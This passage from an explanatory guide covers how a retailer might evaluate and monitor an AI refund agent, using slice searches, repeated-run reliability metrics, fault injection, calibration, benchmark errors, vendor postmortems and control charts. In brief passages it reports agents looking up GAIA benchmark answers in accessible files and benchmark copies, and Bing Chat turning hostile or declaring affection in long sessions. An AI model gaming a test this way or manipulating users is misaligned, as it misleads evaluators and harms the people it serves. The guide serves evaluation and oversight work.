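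The correction can hide smaller problems, because a modest difference in a small slice rarely meets such a strict threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a less strict alternative that aims to limit the average share of false findings among those reported.

The evaluators can also check each finding on new refunds, which must play no part in finding or defining the slice. If they retest the five false alarms at the 5% level, on average only 0.25 of them will appear significant again. Researchers with a fixed dataset usually have to set part of it aside in advance. *SubROC* (2025), for example, searches for subgroups in one part and tests them in another. The retailer can instead draw more refunds from the suspicious slice. Its second sample of 200 foreign-currency refunds both confirmed the problem and narrowed the estimate.

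*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) combined a search with this kind of confirmation. Its method, JANUS, takes a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compares error rates with and without each one. It then shuffles the yes-or-no labels among the cases to create "decoys", which show how large a difference can arise by chance. A property that stands out from the decoys must also show a difference of at least ten percentage points, in the same direction, on data set aside for this check.

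The researchers tried JANUS on 160 questions in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a code in linked tables. The model failed 65% of the questions that required a long chain of lookups, compared with 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, four of which also involved long chains and so probably reflected the same problem. It confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks.

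JANUS was no better than the standard methods. With the same confirmation step, Benjamini-Hochberg at a 10% level confirmed the same six patterns. To measure false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained. Depending on the dataset, JANUS still confirmed at least one false pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of trials, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for Benjamini-Hochberg. The confirmation step probably matters more to the retailer than the choice between JANUS and Benjamini-Hochberg.

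### Why no search can rule out blind spots

The same study shows that JANUS can miss substantial weaknesses. Repantis and colleagues simulated data in which one property raised the error rate. With samples the same size as the study's, JANUS confirmed a difference of 15 percentage points in fewer than 10% of simulations. The difference had to be about 36 to 47 points for JANUS to have an 80% chance of confirming it. The models could therefore have had substantial weaknesses on the two public benchmarks even though JANUS confirmed none.

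The retailer's sample has similar limits. Suppose 20 refunds a month involve a discontinued gift card and the agent pays all of them to the wrong customer. A random sample of 400 has about a 44% chance of including none of them. If it includes only one, the experts may not recognise a pattern. Clustering won't help if the embedding doesn't capture the type of payment. Clerks can't test for the problem if they have forgotten that the card existed.

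More searching can find more blind spots but cannot show that none remain, because nobody can list every possible slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give users a false sense of security, and advise them to keep running standard evaluations on representative test sets.

A random sample still puts an upper limit on how many failures undiscovered blind spots are likely to contain. The experts found six failures among 380 home-currency refunds, which gives an exact 95% interval with an upper end of about 3.4%. If the retailer handles 9,500 such refunds a month, that upper end corresponds to about 320 wrong refunds, including any in undiscovered blind spots. That total could easily include the 20 gift-card refunds.

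## Testing repeated runs and disturbed conditions

So far, the retailer's experts have checked only one run of the agent on each refund. Because a language model's responses vary, one wrong result doesn't show whether the agent would get that refund wrong every time or only on that run.

Suppose two agents each get 10% of requests wrong. One always fails on the same 10% and always succeeds on the rest. The other has a 10% chance of failing on any request. If the evaluators run each request once, both agents score about 90%, and the score can't tell them apart. Five independent runs of each request can:

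| | Always fails the same 10% | Fails any request 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Requests on which all five runs succeed | 90% | 0.9⁵ = 59% |
| Requests on which all five runs fail | 10% | 0.1⁵ = 0.001% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.0 | 0.64 |

*Outcome consistency* is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all requests, where *p* is the agent's chance of succeeding on a request. For each request, (2*p* − 1)² is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If the agent always fails on the same requests and always succeeds on the rest, every *p* is 0 or 1, so its outcome consistency is 1.0. If it has a 10% chance of failing on each request, every *p* is 0.9, so its outcome consistency is 0.64.

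In practice, the evaluators have to estimate *p* from the runs. With only five runs, the agent with random failures would score about 0.71 on average, because five runs often agree by chance. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

Fixed failures are easier to oversee than random ones if someone can work out what the failed requests have in common. If they all involve foreign currencies, and such requests make up a tenth of the work, the retailer can send that tenth to a clerk, who will see every failure. If failures are random, a clerk who checks a tenth of the work will see only about a tenth of the failures, whichever tenth the retailer picks.

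The retailer could reduce random failures by running each decision five times before paying anything and following the majority. If the runs are independent, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. This costs five times as much, and it doesn't help with requests that the agent gets wrong on every run.

A real agent probably has both kinds of failure. If the refund agent always uses today's exchange rate for a certain type of order, it will get those refunds wrong on every run. If it sometimes forgets to look up a rate, the results will vary. To find out which failures the agent has, the retailer can replay recorded requests on a copy that cannot move money, restoring the order data to the same state before each run.

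Repeated runs do not replace a larger sample of requests. Five runs of 200 requests produce 1,000 results, but if the same requests fail in every run, the four extra runs add no information about the overall failure rate. At a failure rate of 3%, the standard error would then be 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points if failures occurred at random in each run.

### Scores that require every run to succeed

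A common score for repeated runs is *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task. *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates it from *n* runs with *c* successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, so the formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs, pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but ten runs are too few to support that conclusion. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time. The formula is correct on average over many sets of runs, but its estimate for a single task is very unstable. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and one fewer would have lowered it to zero.

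A less strict measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It makes sense when someone can try several answers and keep the one that works, as with a program that has reliable tests. A customer asking for a refund normally gets one decision, so *pass^k* is more relevant there.

Evaluators can also look at tasks individually. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them on every run, on some runs, or on no runs. It compares two settings, such as old and new instructions, by applying the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the number of successes on each task. The test can detect a partial improvement, such as a rise from one success to two, that pass^k might miss.

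### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covers more than repeated success. It derives four dimensions of reliability, with twelve metrics, from how engineers judge reliability in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | How to calculate it |
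|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | Outcome | Average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks |
| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in their mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average edit distance between runs' action sequences |
| | Resources | exp(−*v*), where *v* is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
| **Robustness** | Faults | Accuracy with tool faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
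| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompts | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| **Predictability** | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a successful task has higher confidence than a failed one |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)² |
| **Safety** | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken constraint |
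| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity among tasks with a broken constraint |

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, as 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. They kept it out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

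They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks, in which an agent changes bookings or issues refunds under a written policy.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature to zero to reduce random variation in the model's choice of words. Results can still vary because of small differences in how busy servers carry out the arithmetic. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, injected tool faults with a probability of 0.2, and changed data formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

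### How much reliability improved

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. They found moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives its scores by dimension, which the table sets beside those of two older models:

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
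|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 12.9% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| GAIA, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 33.2% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GAIA, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

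Gains in accuracy and reliability are hard to compare directly because the two started from such different levels. Claude 3 Haiku got 13% of GAIA right but scored 0.69 for reliability, so reliability had less room to rise. A fairer comparison is how much of the distance between Claude 3 Haiku's score and a perfect score GPT-5.5 covered. On GAIA, it covered 57% of the distance for accuracy and 32% for reliability. On τ-bench, the figures were 74% and 63%. Reliability lagged on both, but the gap on τ-bench was modest. Claude 3 Haiku was a small model for its time, so this comparison probably overstates the progress.

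The breakdown supports the researchers' conclusion better than the overall score does. On GAIA, almost all of the net rise in the overall score came from predictability, while consistency fell from 0.71 to 0.61. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

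A system can also score high on consistency because it fails consistently. In Princeton's *Benchmark* table for GAIA, four models share the highest outcome consistency, 0.84. One of them, Claude 3 Haiku, nearly always fails. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.60, though it answered almost five times as many questions correctly as Claude 3 Haiku. The retailer should therefore always read outcome consistency alongside the success rate.

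Agents were more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA, the average scores were 0.83 for types and 0.67 for order. Part of this gap follows from the metrics, since two runs with the same actions in a different order get full marks for types but lose marks for order. The gap still matters for auditing, because an auditor who has learned to follow one trace may find the next one arranged differently.

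### Rewording and technical faults

Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording an instruction hurt agents more than technical faults did. The averages of the published scores for the 15 models show that this depends on the benchmark:

| Disturbance | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| Changed formats | 0.98 | about 0.92 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.82 | about 0.90 |

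On GAIA, the average model lost 18% of its accuracy after rewording. On τ-bench, rewording reduced accuracy only slightly more than changing formats did. The researchers suggest that an agent doing τ-bench's airline tasks has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited harm. On GAIA, the same misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on the mistake. Refunds are more like the airline tasks than the GAIA tasks.

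The rewordings imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They are supposed to preserve the meaning, but some of GPT-4o's rewordings changed it. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published rewording asks for the population of Paris, which removes a step and makes the question easier. Other rewordings may have made tasks harder or lost a detail, so some of the measured drop could come from bad paraphrases. The retailer should have a clerk read each rewording and confirm that the correct decision has not changed.

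The high scores for tool faults are less reassuring because the agent probably sees few faults. When the test software injects a fault, it first retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases. If the software follows the published outline, the agent therefore sees a fault on about 2.1% of its calls, rather than the stated 20%. Even in this mild test, GPT-5.2 lost 38% of its accuracy on GAIA, though it lost none on τ-bench.

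*Claw-Eval* (2026) used a harsher test, in which each call to a simulated service failed with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. Of these failures, 70% were error messages and 30% were delays of two to four seconds. As the failure rate rose from 0 to 0.6, the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share they solved all three times dropped sharply. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, solving 56.5% of tasks on all three attempts at the highest rate, but the gap between these two shares still grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points for this model.

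These results are evidence against the idea that agents have nearly mastered tool faults. They also support the broader claim that an agent can be capable without being reliable, because agents that could still work around the faults often did so in only some runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro started with a higher score than GLM-5-Turbo, but its score fell by nearly twice as much.

### Calibration and discrimination

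An agent's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the success rate. Among tasks on which the agent reports 80%, it should succeed on 80%. To measure this, evaluators sort tasks into bins by confidence and calculate

calibration = 1 − Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |success rateᵦ − average confidenceᵦ|

where *n*ᵦ is the number of tasks in bin *b* and *N* is the total.

*Discrimination* is the ability to give successful tasks higher confidence than failed ones. It is measured by AUROC, as in the sepsis studies, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

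For deciding which refunds to check, an agent's discrimination is more useful than its calibration. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to find the failures because they are all the same. Another agent might report 60% on every success and 50% on every failure. It is badly calibrated if it usually succeeds, but its discrimination is perfect, and a clerk who checked every task marked 50% would see every failure.

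The three models from the earlier table show how differently the two measures have moved:

| Model | Calibration, GAIA | Discrimination, GAIA | Calibration, τ-bench | Discrimination, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.76 | about 0.90 | about 0.72 |

On GAIA, GPT-5.5's calibration score was more than double GPT-5.2's, but its discrimination, the ability to separate its successes from its failures, was slightly worse. On τ-bench, both calibration and discrimination improved. Rabanser and colleagues report the same split across the wider set of models, with some of the most recent ones getting worse at discrimination on GAIA.

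The improvement on τ-bench had little practical value for most models. Having an agent skip the tasks on which it was least confident worked no better than skipping tasks at random, except with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, where it worked modestly better. With 26 tasks, these results are noisy, but they are a reason for caution about sending only low-confidence refunds to a clerk.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, but it also rewards accuracy. The agent that reports 90% on everything would have an average squared error of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and so a Brier score of 0.91. The best average score among the 15 real models was 0.84. An agent with useless confidence could rank first on predictability just by being right more often. The overall reliability score includes the Brier score, so it is not fully independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues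 intended it to be. Without this effect, the rise in reliability would probably look even smaller.

These results apply only to agents' self-reported confidence. Other methods, such as a separate judge or the model's internal probabilities, might work better. The study used self-reports because providers often don't expose those probabilities and a separate judge adds cost and delay.

### Designing disturbances from real operations

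The retailer can use these methods, but it should take the disturbances from its own logs. In the Rabanser study, 90% of injected faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network failures, all of which produce an error. Only 10% were incomplete, malformed or empty responses. These responses are more dangerous for refunds, because an agent may treat an empty delivery record as proof that the parcel never arrived.

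*ReliabilityBench* (2026) shows how to create both kinds. Its software sits between the agent and each tool. On some calls it returns an error message, and on others it runs the tool and then alters the response. It also changes the request, first with synonyms, new date formats and reordered conditions, then with irrelevant details and corrections halfway through the task. The study used only two runs per condition and two older models, so its design is more useful than its scores.

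For each disturbance, the evaluators have to decide in advance what the agent should do. Some disturbances leave the correct decision unchanged, while others mean that the agent should stop and ask. The retailer's list might look like this:

| Disturbance | How to create it | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Tool outage | The payment goes through, but the tool reports a timeout | Check whether the money has gone before trying again |
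| Changed format | Swap the day and month in delivery dates, and label the new format | Make the same decision as before |
| Missing field | Remove the delivery date | Look elsewhere or hand over, but do not guess |
| Ambiguous request | The customer has two parcels and asks for a refund on "the order" | Ask which one |
| Long session | Put the request after 30 messages of complaints and corrections | Use the latest correction and the same policy |

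If the evaluators scored only the decision to pay or refuse, an agent that correctly guessed the missing delivery date would pass. The payment timeout is worth testing separately because an agent that handles most faults well by retrying could pay the customer twice.

Long sessions need their own test because most benchmarks use short tasks. Rabanser and colleagues cite Bing Chat, which in early 2023 became hostile or declared affection for users during long conversations, until Microsoft limited conversation length. They do not measure errors that build up over a session, leaving that to future work. The retailer can run the same request in a new session and at the end of a long one, then compare the results.

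It helps to introduce disturbances one at a time before combining them. *ReliabilityBench* tests timeouts, rate limits and partial responses both separately and together. If the retailer started with a combination, it would see that the agent had failed but not which fault had caused the failure.

Faults are usually much more frequent in such a test than in live work, so evaluators need to weight the resulting failure rate by how often the faults occur in live work before using it to estimate failures in a normal month. Suppose the order database times out during 1% of refunds, or 100 a month, and the agent gets 20% of those wrong instead of 3%. That is 20 wrong refunds instead of 3, or 17 extra failures a month. If the agent pays twice in those cases, the retailer may still want to fix them before more frequent failures that cost less.

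### Faults in the benchmarks

Some apparent agent failures are errors in the test. Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks had faults, so the Rabanser study used only the other 26. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned tasks describes wrong passenger details in the answer key, cancellations that the test expects but the airline's policy forbids, ambiguous instructions, and requests that are impossible because they refer to past dates.

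When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the cleaned one, accuracy rose for every agent, and calibration improved more than any other reliability measure. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, perhaps because an agent can fail a broken task in the same way every time. The retailer's reference labels can also be wrong, so the experts should recheck the label whenever the agent confidently gives the same "wrong" answer on all five runs.

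Agents could find the answers to GAIA tasks, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The correct answer was in a file that the agent could open, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The Princeton team blocked access to both before the final version. It also found that a missing component in its own software had made every task with a certain type of spreadsheet fail.

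The team also corrected its outcome-consistency formula. The preprint's version scored a task 0 unless all runs agreed, so a task with four successes in five runs scored the same as one that succeeded about half the time. Under the corrected formula, four out of five scores 0.36. Outcome-consistency figures from the preprint are therefore not comparable with those in the final paper.

### Objections to the study

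Two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and a single task makes up almost 4% of the τ-bench result. Rabanser and colleagues also ran each benchmark with only one *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. They accept that another scaffold could produce a qualitatively different profile, and plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. The retailer should use Rabanser's study as a source of methods and likely weaknesses, and measure its own agent.

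The safety scores rely on GPT-4o as a judge, so they share the usual problems of model judges. On τ-bench, the violations it flagged most often were incorrect charges and refunds. It flagged violations in about 64% of tasks for Claude 3 Haiku and 5% for GPT-5.2, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Judge error alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

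The severity scores are less convincing. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate, but the average weights for these two models were 0.70 and 0.63, where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. The cut-offs are also lenient, since a score labelled "high" in the judge's instructions can count as medium in the metric. The researchers acknowledge the weakness of model-based scoring and want to add human-validated measures.

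Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of metrics and weights is also subjective, but say users can change the weights or leave out a metric. A retailer has little reason to care whether the agent checks the order or the delivery record first, as long as two customers with the same claim get the same answer. Someone using an agent for brainstorming would want the results to vary between runs.

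Later work has kept the dimensions but moved away from a single score. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds recoverability and governability for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports each measure separately and sets the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. That seems the better approach for refunds, because a good average does not make up for paying the wrong customer, and a minimum set afterwards is easy to adjust to fit the agent's results.

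As an agent becomes more accurate, its outcomes can vary less between runs. At 90% accuracy, outcome consistency can be as low as 0.64, but at the refund agent's 97% it cannot fall below 0.88. This partly supports a more basic objection, that separate reliability tests will become redundant as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues reply that accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The retailer still needs to know whether its agent gets the same kinds of refund wrong each time before it can decide where to put its clerks.

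Engineers may also object to the word "reliability", which in their field means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues reply that general-purpose agents have no agreed definition of failure and no fixed range of tasks, so they offer a practical set of measurements. The retailer, however, has written down what counts as a failure and which requests its agent may handle, so it can estimate the probability that engineers mean, as long as those conditions hold.

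## Detecting decline after release

The retailer's estimated failure rate of 3% is for the month when the experts checked its agent. *Drift* is a change over time in the inputs, the right answers or the system itself that alters the failure rate. A different mix of requests can raise the rate, and a change in the refund policy or the model can raise it even if the requests look the same. Software can track the mix of requests, but someone has to check refunds to find out how often the agent is wrong.

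### When inputs or right answers change

Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli health provider, uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients are at risk of hospital admission, so that nurses can follow them up first. In mid-2023, its monitoring of the model's inputs detected a shift in patients' latest blood test results for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports a simulation that ran the model at three-month intervals with and without a correction for the shift. By 18 months, the shift would have changed the absolute risk score by more than 0.1% for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1% for about 1% of them.

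These effects are small, and the simulation compares scores with other scores, not with later hospital admissions. Clalit detected a real shift without labels, but that does not show that its predictions got worse. The same shift in a more influential input could have done more damage.

The right answer can also change while the inputs stay the same. In 2016 an international task force published a new definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which requires organ dysfunction as well as infection, rather than just infection with signs of inflammation. A patient with an infection, a fever and a fast pulse could have sepsis under the old definition but not under the new one. A model trained on the old definition would then be wrong about patients it had previously classified correctly.

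Real events often combine several causes of decline. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists changes in coding practice, laboratory equipment, patients and clinical practice as reasons medical models decline, and describes the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment in which older models performed unpredictably. The pandemic changed both who came to hospital and what a cough and low oxygen were likely to mean.

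### Anthropic's faults in 2025

An AI system can get worse even if nobody retrains the model, because the software and hardware that run it can change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were wrongly sent to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got many poor answers while others saw no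 change.

The second fault was a wrong setting that engineers deployed on 25 August. It occasionally gave high probability to text that should have been very unlikely, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The third came from new code for choosing the next piece of text, released at about the same time. Engineers had removed a workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. This exposed a bug in the compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions. A shortcut for finding the most probable options sometimes returned completely wrong ones, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

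Users noticed the decline first and began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. When the reports became more frequent in late August, it opened an investigation that uncovered all three faults. Engineers first observed the compiler bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and later found that complaints about Claude Opus 3 were consistent with it.

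Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and early releases to small groups. It says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Noise could hide the first fault. If 0.8% of requests go wrong, a test score can fall by at most 0.8 percentage points, while the standard error alone is about 0.9 points on a test of 1,000 questions with 90% accuracy.

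Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which Claude had performed badly. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's server change. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. A test on a separate copy of the model cannot detect that live requests are going to the wrong servers.

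### Three product changes in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives a similar account of March and April 2026. This time the causes were three changes to Claude Code and related products:

| Change | In effect | How it came to light | Why earlier checks did not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waits | 4 March to 7 April | Users said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
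| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices | It began only after a session had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | During the investigation, one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop | Weeks of testing on the original set had shown no decline |

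Anthropic's tests had detected the loss from the first change, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The second change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff.

The second change also had an effect that Anthropic could have measured without judging any answers. Claude Code normally reuses stored work from earlier requests, which makes the next request cheaper. The bug prevented this, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Tracking how often requests reused stored work might have revealed the problem sooner.

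A company that relies on users to find faults risks losing their trust and their business. Fortune (2026) reported that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Both accounts of the causes come from Anthropic, which has an interest in how customers see the faults.

The 2025 faults, unlike the 2026 changes, affected companies that call Claude directly through Anthropic's programming interface. If the retailer's agent had used Sonnet 4 this way, its results could have worsened without any change in the model's name or the agent's instructions.

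### When users change how they use a system

Users can report a decline even when investigators cannot find one large fault. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex attributed complaints to several smaller issues and to "shifts in behavior over time". New features such as compaction, which condenses a long session so that it can continue, had encouraged some of these shifts.

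That phrase could refer to users, the software or both, so it is not clear that use changed. But a feature that makes long sessions possible may lead people to attempt longer tasks, and the same agent may then fail more often. The retailer's customers might learn that the agent asks fewer questions about "damaged" goods and start using the word for small scratches.

An investigation that finds no large fault does not prove that none exists. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a self-published account by the user johnzfitch, a regression first released on 1 October 2025 was still present after OpenAI's investigation. The user reported its cause, with benchmarks, on 8 January 2026, more than three months after the release, and a fix followed soon afterwards.

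### A control chart for the refund agent

To distinguish a real rise in failures from chance, the retailer can have its experts check a new random sample every month and plot the results on a *control chart*. The chart has a limit that the observed failure rate would rarely exceed by chance. A common choice is three standard errors, or "three sigma", above the baseline rate *p*:

upper limit = *p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

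With a baseline of 3% and 400 checked refunds a month, the limit is about 5.6%, so the chart gives an alarm when the experts find 23 or more failures in a month. If the true rate stays at 3%, a false alarm happens in about 0.26% of months, or once every 32 years.

Such a strict limit makes the chart slow to detect smaller rises. Suppose the true failure rate rises to 5%, which means 200 more wrong refunds a month. The experts will find 20 failures in an average month, still below the limit, so the chart will give an alarm in only about 28% of months. The average wait for an alarm is 3.6 months, and there is about a one in seven chance of no alarm in the first six months.

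With 1,600 checks a month, the limit falls to about 4.3% and the chance of an alarm rises to about 91%, but this takes four times as much expert work. Another option is to keep the 400 checks and set the limit at two standard errors. The chart then gives an alarm at 19 failures, which happens in about 62% of months if the true rate is 5%. It also gives a false alarm about once every 28 months. That is probably a good trade-off if the first response to an alarm is only to check more refunds.

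The chart also depends on the baseline, which the retailer estimated from 12 failures in 400 checks. If the agent's true rate was 2% at approval, it could double to 4% and still exceed the three-sigma limit in only about 5% of months. If the true rate was already 4%, an alarm might lead the retailer to look for a decline that never happened. A larger sample before release would make either mistake less likely.

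Monthly totals can also hide short faults. The agent handles about 330 requests a day. If a fault raises the failure rate to 30% for one day, it adds about 90 wrong refunds, but the monthly rate rises only from 3% to 3.9%. The monthly sample would probably include about 13 refunds from that day, too few to affect the total much.

### How a cumulative sum chart works

A control chart with a monthly limit treats 22 failures in one month as no alarm, even if the previous month also had 22. A *cumulative sum chart* (CUSUM) adds up the excess from month to month:

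*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 16)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of failures in month *t*, and *S*ₜ is the running total. The number 16 is halfway between the 12 failures expected at a 3% rate and the 20 expected at 5%. At the baseline rate, most months have fewer than 16 failures, so the total usually stays at or near zero.

Suppose the retailer sets the alarm at a total of 8, and the experts find 18, 20 and 19 failures in three successive months. The total rises from zero to 2, then 6, then 9, so the chart gives an alarm in the third month. None of these months exceeds the monthly limit of 23 failures.

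This alarm level produces about as few false alarms as the three-sigma limit, which allows a fair comparison. The table shows the average number of months before each chart gives an alarm:

| True failure rate | Three-sigma monthly limit | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (false alarm) | about 380 | about 400 |
| 4% | 18 | 10 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The cumulative sum helps most with a small, lasting rise in the failure rate. If the rate suddenly jumped to 8%, either chart would almost always give an alarm in the first month.

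Both charts depend on the experts judging refunds by the same standard every month. If the experts become stricter, the failure rate will seem to rise even if the agent has not changed. The retailer can test for this by mixing some old refunds into each month's sample without telling the experts which ones.

### What the retailer can track without labels

Many organisations cannot get enough expert labels for such charts. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) says that labels for medical AI are scarce after deployment, and that clinicians often calculate average performance by hand and sporadically. The paper excludes language models because monitoring remains unsolved even for simpler predictive systems.

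The retailer can still track several signals for all 10,000 requests:

| Signal | What a change might reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs | More foreign orders or a new date format | The agent may handle the new mix well |
| Agent's confidence | More requests that it finds difficult | Confidence can stay high in a blind spot |
| Retries | A failing database or payment tool | The agent may accept a wrong record without retrying |
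| Human corrections | More errors that clerks notice | Corrections also fall when clerks have less time to check |

The size of an input shift is a poor guide to the harm it does. One common measure, the *population stability index*, compares each group's old share *a* with its new share *b*:

index = Σ (*b* − *a*) × ln(*b* / *a*)

Suppose foreign-currency orders rise from 5% to 10% of requests. The index is about 0.04, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as no notable change. But the agent gets 30% of foreign-currency refunds wrong, compared with 1.6% of other refunds, so its overall failure rate rises from 3.0% to about 4.4%. If the failure rate within each group has not changed, the retailer can calculate this increase without new labels because it already knows those rates.

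*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a more elaborate method, D3M, which samples plausible variants of a model and uses their disagreement on new inputs as a sign that the model has become unreliable. According to the paper, earlier monitors of this kind need the training data after deployment and offer no guarantee against false alarms when a shift in the data is harmless. D3M is designed to solve both problems without retraining the model.

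### Why these estimates fail when the right answer changes

If an agent's confidence is well calibrated, the retailer can estimate the agent's failure rate by subtracting its average confidence over all requests from 100%. An average confidence of 97% implies a failure rate of 3%. When requests get harder, the agent's confidence should fall and the estimated failure rate should rise.

Now suppose the retailer shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 but forgets to update the agent's instructions. Requests made between day 15 and day 30 account for 8% of the total, and under the old policy the agent decided 97% of them correctly. Under the new policy, those same decisions are wrong. Its overall failure rate becomes

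0.92 × 3% + 0.08 × 97% ≈ 10.5%

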